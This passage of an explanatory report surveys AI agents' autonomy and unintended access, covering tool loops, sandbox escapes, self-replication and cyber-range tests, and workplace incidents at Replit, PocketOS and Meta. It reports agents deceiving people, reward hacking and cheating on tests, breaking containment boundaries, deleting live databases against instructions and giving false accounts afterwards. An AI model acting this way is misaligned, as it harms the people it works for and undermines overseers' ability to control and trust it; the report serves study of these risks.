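# Autonomous action and unintended access in current AI systems, and how tools change the risk

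## What it means for an AI system to act on its own or exceed its access

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an *agent* by running it in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and continues without waiting for a person. Agents write software, search the web and fill in forms. Companies and governments also have them attack practice computer networks to measure how well they can do it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether agents act on their own initiative and whether they reach systems that nobody meant them to reach then became practical questions. People who agree on every fact can still answer either question differently, because "initiative"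 and "access" each cover several different things.

### The tool loop

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent how many of last month's orders are still unpaid. The model cannot open the shop's files itself. It receives the owner's question and a description of the available tools as text. Here there is one tool, which runs commands on the shop's computer. The model writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives a command, in this case to list the files in a folder. The program around the model, known as the *scaffold* or *harness*, reads the call, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The output is two file names, "orders" and "notes". The scaffold then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes a second command to count the lines marked "unpaid" in the orders file. The scaffold runs that too and sends back the result,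 14. The loop stops when the model answers the owner without writing another tool call.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the same arrangement: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the code that runs in between. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the same loop and can complete several searches before the developer's program receives any response.

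Without a scaffold, only the text remains. A model with no tools could write a flawless command for deleting the orders file, and the file would still be there. All of a model's direct access to other systems therefore comes from the program around it. (Indirect access is another matter, since a person may read the command and paste it into a terminal.)

A developer who gives an agent a tool may not know how much access it provides. A tool that looks up one order by its number does only that, but a tool that runs any command can do whatever the machine and its network connections allow, including things the developer never considered. OpenAI's research environment, for instance, gave agents a command line, a programming language, a browser and a way to install software, and relied on separate controls for the network boundary. With tools this general, what an agent can reach depends mostly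 on those separate controls.

Each result also shapes the next command. If the orders file had been locked, the model would have received "permission denied" as text, like any other result, and would have had to respond. It might have asked the owner a question, admitted that it could not finish, or issued a command to try to get around the lock.

### What a system can do, tends to do and may do

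A model's ability to get around access controls is separate from its tendency to do so when given the chance, and both are separate from whether the owner has permitted it. Evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of an AI system that can write malicious code when directed to but consistently doesn't otherwise. A test of its coding skill would not measure how likely it is to write such code without being directed to.

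Larger assessments use much the same division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, treats capability, propensity and deployment environment as separate conditions that would all have to be met before humans could lose control of AI systems. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. These categories are similar, but METR's "opportunity" concerns whether a harmful attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place, not whether anyone permitted it.

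A model's tendency to take harmful actions is harder to measure than its ability to take them, because a model that never does so may not know how. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving each agent two simulated tools that would finish the same task, one safe and one harmful. It told the agent that both would work, but explicitly warned it against the harmful tool and described the damage that tool would cause. The safe tool then returned errors, while messages added six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of money. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model picks the harmful tool. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warnings.

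Newer models have since overtaken both of these, and the test measures what a model does when the safe route fails, which may be very different from what it does in ordinary use. The more lasting result is that a model's general capability had little to do with its score, so a stronger model is not necessarily more reckless or safer.

A model's tendency to act on its own or exceed its access also varies with the set-up around it. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a hacking exercise. By OpenAI's own figure, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the production ChatGPT harness with its standing instructions. The effect may sometimes be smaller, but even a much smaller drop would make it misleading to quote a model's tendency without naming the harness.

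People decide how much an agent is permitted to do on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes autonomy as the developer's design decision about how far the agent operates without its user. A developer can let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run all day unsupervised, or make a far more capable agent stop for approval before every step.

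Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can act with different degrees of autonomy. By default, it asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two older ways to avoid repeated approvals: a built-in *sandbox*, which is a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems, and a setting that removes every permission prompt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas improved ability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic therefore infers that the models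 could already handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

"May" can also refer to either what a computer's controls allow or what the agent's operators intend, and the two seldom match. An agent's *scope* is the set of systems and methods its operators intended it to use for the task. The shop owner's computer might let the agent read the payroll, but the payroll is in scope only if the owner meant the agent to use it for the task.

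### Three senses of initiative

The shop's agent listed the folder before counting the lines, though nobody had told it to. Choosing the steps of an assigned task is a modest form of initiative, and it is why people use agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places it at the third of five levels, where the agent "takes initiative in task planning and execution" and the user mostly gives feedback.

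An agent goes further when it adopts a means that nobody requested. Suppose the orders file is locked, and the agent opens it with a colleague's password that it found in the notes file. The agent is still pursuing the owner's goal, but the owner would probably have refused to allow this method. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a much graver example. An agent with a security exercise to solve created false identities and used them to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with the exercise.

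METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue with 44 entries, grades such conduct by overreach, which METR defines as "how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went". It can be hard to tell whether an agent acted knowingly. AISI, for example, could not establish when its agents had registered that they were dealing with real people, or how far they had treated the situation as a fictional test.

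In the remaining sense, the agent pursues an end unrelated to its task. For example, it reports its 14 unpaid orders, then opens a trading account and begins to build up money for no purpose the owner gave it. This is probably what most people mean by an AI system "acting on its own". It also requires stronger evidence, because an investigator has to rule out that the strange action was a roundabout way of finishing the job. METR's term *rogue deployment* can mislead here because its definition, "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission", does not depend on purpose. It would include agents that quietly launched further agents to finish their assigned work.

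It can be hard to tell an ordinary step from a method nobody asked for. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The missing rule hardly makes fake identities a normal step, but it meant that someone had to work out the scope afterwards. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in training, where a hidden shortcut is sometimes exactly what the developers want from an intelligent agent. All of these distinctions compare what the agent did with what its operators asked for, so they don't depend on whether a model has intentions as a person does.

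### Three routes to unintended access

*Unintended access* is the use of a system, account or data that the operators did not intend the agent to use, whether or not a technical barrier was in place. The word "escape" fits only some of these cases.

Operators may grant permissions too widely. If the shop owner runs the agent under her own account, it can open the payroll without any control failing. AISI's incident was of this type. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, but this also connected them to everyone on the open internet. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox.

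Operators may also intend a boundary but set it up wrongly. For example, they may believe that the agent is offline when one mistaken setting has left the connection open. The agent needs no skill to cross such a boundary, and it may see no sign that the boundary exists. If its instructions describe the environment as closed, a real company's website can look like part of the exercise.

The third route is breaking a boundary. The agent gets past a barrier that was working as its operators intended, either by exploiting a software flaw or by using someone else's credentials. Using the colleague's password is a small example. OpenAI's incident is a large one, because its agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages.

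Each route points to a different failure. Overly wide permissions reflect the operators' judgement, while a wrongly set boundary reflects how carefully they carried out their plan. A broken boundary is also evidence about the agent, which must have been able to defeat the barrier and acted to do so. Each case below is classified by both the kind of initiative and the route of access, which vary independently. An agent taking an ordinary step can pass through a gap that its operators left open, and an agent can adopt extreme means, as at AISI, while every network control works as configured.

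### Test conditions and reward hacking

Much of the evidence comes from security tests, which run under different conditions from ordinary products. A common format is the *capture-the-flag task*, in which the agent must retrieve a secret string from a target machine. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, but the sandbox is seldom completely sealed because the work often requires extra software. OpenAI's sandboxes used internal copies of public software collections so that agents would not need to contact the public ones. Each such opening is another part of the boundary that has to be secured.

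Testers also tend to switch off the *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in released models. With a filter running, a low score might show only that the filter had worked. OpenAI and AISI want to know the most the underlying model can do so they can judge what safeguards it needs, and AISI also tries to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. The results therefore describe a configuration the public cannot use. They are still some evidence of how the model tends to act, because removing a filter does not instruct an agent to attack anyone and leaves the model's own training in place.

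A good score in such a test can be misleading, because the system may have obtained it by a route that the designers of the task did not intend. This is called *reward hacking*. It matters most in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers therefore have to design training tasks carefully, or the model learns to exploit loopholes. OpenAI found a clear case in its own training records. An agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a flaw that gave it access to the original, and copied it. The copy scored well, so the training reinforced the behaviour.

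Reward hacking is usually a case of unrequested means, because the agent is still trying to get a good result on the assigned task. It does not always involve unintended access. An agent that writes a program that works only on the test's examples, for instance, does not exceed its access by doing so. But if the answers are stored on a system outside the agent's scope, the agent must enter that system to use them.

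AISI uses the word "cheating" for actions that reach a goal by a shortcut and are "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat*, 2026). Every model that AISI had tested for cheating by July 2026 attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left it out of their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Investigators therefore have to check an agent's own account of what it did against the tool calls and results in the *transcript*, the full record of the run.

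## Early tests of autonomy: GPT-4, o1 and RepliBench

Researchers began testing language models for autonomy before the models could do much on their own. In early 2023, OpenAI gave ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, access to GPT-4 before its release. The team tested whether the model, run as an agent, could gather money and computing power and keep copies of itself running. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the safety report published with the model, described it as ineffective at this.

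### The TaskRabbit episode

According to a March retelling by Boing Boing (2023), GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out, so it messaged a freelancer on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The freelancer asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and made up an excuse.

The testers, ARC Evals, later published a fuller record, *The TaskRabbit example*, which separates the model's text from the researcher's. The idea of hiring a person came from the prompt, which told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a paid CAPTCHA-solving service, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account there. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked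 as the model instructed and described each page to it in text.

The model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account. Logging in then brought up another CAPTCHA. The model planned to delegate it to another copy of itself, which could not have seen the picture either. The researcher replaced that plan with a line, written as the model's own thought, pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot only after this change.

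When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" in its reasoning and replied that it had a vision impairment. The researcher wrote neither the reasoning nor the lie. The model still didn't get into the account, because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it submitted the worker's answer. The researcher stopped there, not wanting to press the worker further.

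*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay, objects that the public heard sensational accounts of a lying, manipulative AI while very few people read the record. The objection is fair about the hiring, which the model was assigned to do. It is weaker about the lie, which nobody had explicitly requested, although the prompt came fairly close by giving the model a false name. GPT-4 gained no unintended access, because ARC Evals had supplied the accounts and wanted it to get past the CAPTCHA.

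Later agents have gone further with less help: nobody had suggested deception to the AISI agents that invented false identities.

### Twelve tasks for GPT-4 and Claude

For their next study, the testers stopped helping agents that got stuck. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. They were studying what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning an agent's ability to make money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new machines and change strategy when a plan failed. The threshold for this ability did not require an agent to be able to escape from its developer, because it was also meant to cover models that somebody had already stolen or leaked.

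All 12 tasks were supposed to be easier than that, and the agents still failed most of them. All four found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. That makes nine completions in 48 runs. No agent finished any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small language model on a rented server and stealing a student's login with a deceptive email. (The student had consented, and a human overseer intercepted the messages.)

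One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions on the email task. It researched the wrong person, someone who shared the student's name, and then made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It finally got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting company's sign-up form. Another agent, asked to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model on a dataset that did not exist. A third had to make sure its scaffold would always restart after a failure. It tested its work with a command that would have shut down the scaffold it was running on if the testers had not put a dummy in its place.

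Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation, because better scaffolds, further training or larger models could change the result. They were right to be cautious. In 2024 METR tested GPT-4o on a new suite of 77 tasks, some of which take people several hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) finds that agents now complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress is easy to check. They remain much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

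### A broken exercise and o1

OpenAI trained o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Its system card describes a capture-the-flag task in which the model was supposed to break into software running in a *container*, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. A bug in OpenAI's testing infrastructure kept the container from starting, so the model had nothing to attack.

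While looking for the missing target, the model found that it could reach the service that controlled the containers on the host machine. OpenAI had exposed this service by mistake. The model used the service to find the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it launched a new copy of the container, configured so that the flag appeared in the output, and so obtained the flag without solving the security problem.

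OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects of a model. It also wrote that the episode reflected elements of "instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources, because those help with almost any goal.

Both descriptions seem defensible. A human engineer might well restart a machine that was down, but most would realise that having the restarted machine output the flag defeats the purpose of the exercise, and would report the fault instead. The model gained more control over the host than its operators had intended, but it used that control to get the flag, and OpenAI describes no attempt to keep the control or use it for anything else.

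The model therefore showed initiative by using a means that nobody had requested, which was also reward hacking. It gained access through a misconfigured boundary and reached only OpenAI's own test system. In the July 2026 incident, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had to break a boundary, and they entered another company's systems.

### RepliBench and the parts of self-replication

Kinniment and colleagues had tested replication with a dozen rather miscellaneous tasks. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, was more systematic. It divided self-replication into four skills: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, getting the copy running on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. (The *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.) The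 benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, and the team tested five models on it.

The best of these, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. It did so on 9 of the 20 when the team counted only the hardest version of each. These figures are easy to misread, because the score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model completes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass@10 score is

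1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which passes 50% once *p* is about 6.7%. A model could clear the bar on a task that it fails fourteen times out of fifteen. That is a reasonable way to look for early signs of a dangerous skill, since a determined agent could try again. It is a poor guide to whether the agent could complete the whole sequence, particularly where a failed attempt would alert someone.

The models could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy out weights that had only simple protection. They struggled with the identity checks that banks and other companies run on new customers, and with setting up long-lasting copies of themselves. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

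Models have kept improving, and by December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rates of two leading models on its self-replication tests above 60%. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns related skills. For instance, METR judged that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment early in the year, but not hidden a large one from an active investigation. This fits fairly well with RepliBench, where models were also weak at hiding and surviving, although METR was considering agents that already had access to company computers.

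### How long a task agents can finish

A fixed list of tasks stops being informative once models pass nearly all of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that can be extended by adding longer tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The curve can be written as

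*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. With β equal to 1, for example, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have one of only 30 minutes at 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

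The time horizon measures how hard a task is, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work unsupervised for only two hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The people in the human baseline are also closer to new contractors than to experienced employees who know the project.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the existing tasks soon become too short to measure new models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that figures above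 16 hours were unreliable. A separate analysis by METR (2026) suggests that errors in the human times alone may inflate the leading models' 50% horizons. Correcting them might cut the figures by 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. But it saw the model misread nuanced instructions and prioritise poorly on an open-ended research task.

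The kind of shortcut that had been a curiosity in o1 was frequent enough in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to make the model's time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same standard harness, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated that cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

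METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations in one of the new tasks, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Rapid progress on tasks that a computer can mark has not yet carried over evenly to work that takes judgement.

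### The December 2026 network test

Breaking into a computer network is a long task that a computer can mark, and models have improved at it abruptly. AISI measures this progress with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. On earlier ranges, AISI's experts arranged the weaknesses into a chain for the model to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these, a small, weakly defended company network called The Last Ones.

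In December, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models attempted it.

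| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A GPT-4 agent failed to sign up for web hosting. Three and a half years later, both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

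Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so the result can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an intruder with a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, which meant less to navigate but also fewer ways in. Internet access was off throughout.

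The set-up error matters for interpreting the score, but this case differs from o1's because the models had been assigned to compromise the network, and the error changed only where they started. The models showed a modest kind of initiative, choosing the steps of an assigned task, and they carried it out with great skill.

Complete success on one range also doesn't mean that the models can break into every system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate set of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

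### Ability and inclination

Scores like these are strong evidence of capability, at least under the conditions tested. A success is more informative than a failure, because an agent that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more time. AISI therefore treats the Zero Energy result as a minimum.

The scores provide almost no evidence of what the models tend to do, largely because the tests were designed to measure something else. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they wanted to measure their agents' ability to perform the tasks "rather than their inclination to do so". A study of inclination would have counted refusals as results, but when a model refused in these tests, an overseer rewrote the refusal as a statement that it would plan how to do the task, and let it continue. This happened ten times in the deceptive-email run described above, or for about 6% of the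 agent's actions.

The testers also supplied the motive. The standing prompt for one of the GPT-4 agents gave it the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control over as many resources as it could. If that agent had rented a server and copied itself there, it would have been following instructions. The same goes for Zero Energy, where a model could have solved every run whether it would never attack a network unprompted or would do so at every opportunity.

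The better evidence of what models tend to do came from behavior the testers had not set out to measure: GPT-4's lie, o1's way around the broken exercise and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In each case, a model used a method nobody had asked for to pursue an assigned goal, but none of the cases shows a model pursuing a goal of its own. The cases also don't reliably show how often models use such methods. The first two are single runs that became known because they were striking, and METR notes that the prompts in a test's scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

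This gap hardly mattered in 2023, because an agent that could not fill in a sign-up form posed little danger whatever it was inclined to do. Low test scores were enough to argue that a model was safe. That argument no longer holds for the strongest models, at least for breaking into networks, so much more now depends on what agents do with their access when nobody has told them to attack anything.

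## Workplace agents that exceeded their instructions

Most agents do ordinary work, such as writing software and answering employees' questions, often with access to live company data and working passwords. Between July 2025 and April 2026, two such agents each deleted a company's database, and a third gave advice that exposed sensitive data inside Meta. Nobody had asked any of the three to test security, and there is no sign that an outsider had planted text to mislead them.

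### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he was making an app on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's database.

Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions required it to show him every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody alters the software. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

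The agent's permissions reflected none of this. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, and the agent could always change it. SaaStr takes some of the blame, because its team hadn't realized that the development and preview databases were the same.

According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent first reported that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last login. When he asked whether it had deleted the data without permission, it said yes. It later wrote that it had run a database command because it "panicked" when it saw that the database was empty.

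That explanation is odd, because an empty database has nothing left to delete. An earlier command may have emptied it, or the agent may have misread a failed query. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what happened. The model produced the word "panicked" when asked to explain itself, and that is poor evidence of what caused the action.

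The agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The data was real, but Lemkin described the app as a demo and said he lost about 100 hours of work. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it, but he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That explanation would make the false claim about recovery a confident mistake rather than a cover-up, but it doesn't account for the fake data and fake reports that Lemkin had complained about the day before.

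NDTV reported that Masad confirmed the agent had deleted live data, called the deletion unacceptable, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The evidence for the finer details still comes from Lemkin's screenshots.

### Instructed and enforced limits

Lemkin concluded there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

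An instruction in a prompt is text that the model's training makes it likely to follow. But if the model writes a tool call that breaks the instruction, an ordinary scaffold runs the call because it has no separate check for that rule. Lemkin's freeze existed only in the conversation and the project file, so the database accepted the agent's command like any other valid one.

An enforced limit uses a separate program to check each request against the sender's permissions and refuse any that exceed them. The check doesn't depend on what the model has read or how it has reasoned, so it would still refuse a request from a model that misunderstood the rule, lost track of it in a long conversation or disregarded it.

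The difference matters more the longer an agent runs. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction on one action in a thousand, and that each action is independent of the others. Over a thousand actions, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰

or about 63%. A better model or a clearer instruction can lower the rate, but neither guarantees that it reaches zero. An enforced limit can rule out the actions it covers, provided that somebody has set it up correctly.

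Enforced limits are cruder than instructions. A database can be set to refuse every deletion an agent requests, but it is hard to make it refuse only the ones its owner would regret. Instructions are still useful for that kind of judgement, but on their own they are a poor defence against an outcome the owner could not tolerate even once.

Replit has since started using permissions, rather than instructions, to protect live data. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now works on a separate development database, cannot modify the live one, and reads live data through a copy that it cannot change. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because if it deletes a table from the development database, that change can reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the final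 safeguard depends on the user reading the warning.

### The PocketOS deletion

An enforced limit is only useful if it is narrow enough. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, in which he blames both the maker of the agent and the company that hosted the data.

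The agent was Cursor, a widely used programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. This required an API token, a string that programs use in place of a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

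PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane had not known that it also gave full control of the company's Railway account. Railway's system accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live data.

The instructions were less direct than Lemkin's. The agent later said its rules prohibited guessing. They also prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Neither rule, as quoted, mentioned storage volumes. A sensible employee would have seen that deleting a volume was worse than anything the git rule covered, and the agent wrote as much when Crane questioned it.

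Crane treats that reply as a confession, but it is no better evidence of motive than the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked". The agent's claim that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment is important because, if true, the agent meant to delete staging data and was mistaken about which data it was deleting. The full transcript might settle this, but Crane's post contains only the reply.

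Railway confirms the main events, so they don't depend on the confession. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a live volume. He disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower tokens, but acknowledges that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. He and Crane agree that this token had far more power than its job required.

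On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane believed the newer backups had been deleted with the volume, so he restored one that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway kept emergency copies elsewhere and had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, which made the agent, or Anthropic, which made its model, so the public accounts come only from the customer and the host.

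This case involves two of the routes to unintended access. It is mainly a case of overly broad permissions, because the token was too powerful and the agent could read the file that contained it. But the agent also used a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose, much as the shop's agent might use a colleague's password.

### The same deletion with a narrower token

Railway's project tokens can be limited to a single environment. If the token in that file had worked only in staging, the agent would still have run into the mismatched login, decided to delete the volume, searched the files, found the token and sent the request. But Railway would have refused the request because the volume belonged to the live environment, and the rental firms would have noticed nothing.

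This works only if the token's limits exclude the live system. PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses, probably those of its live services, so a careful employee might reasonably have limited it to the live environment. Railway would then still have accepted the deletion. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion in either environment. Crane asks for tokens to be restricted by type of operation as well as by environment.

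A refusal would not have made the agent less inclined to delete something, and the agent might then have looked for a token with more permissions.

Railway has since changed its system to wait 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested by a program, and the customer can undo the request during that time. Customers who deleted a volume by hand in the dashboard already had this protection. The delay would have helped PocketOS whatever the token's permissions, as long as somebody noticed the loss within 48 hours.

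### Unapproved advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, bases this account on reporting by The Information and The Verge, which drew on internal messages and an incident report.

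No published account describes an explicit order not to post. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script*, the agent was supposed to reply privately to the engineer, but it was evidently able to post on the forum. Meta has not published a detailed account, so it is unclear whether the need for approval was an instruction the agent failed to follow or a technical control that did not work. Meta has also not explained how it closed the exposure, though it said that nobody had mishandled user data.

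Meta's spokesperson blamed the employee who followed the advice, saying that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and that further checks would have prevented the incident. The spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question."

This is fair about the change to data access, which the agent did not make, but less fair about the post, because publishing an answer on a forum is an action and the engineer had not approved it. A private reply would have given the engineer a chance to spot the mistake, though the engineer might equally have missed it and passed the advice on.

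A narrower credential for the agent would have prevented the post but done little else. The second employee's permissions made the exposure possible, and wrong advice from any other source could have caused it too. Of the three agents, this one took the mildest unrequested step, and the people who gained unintended access were Meta's own staff.

### Bad access management or a bad choice

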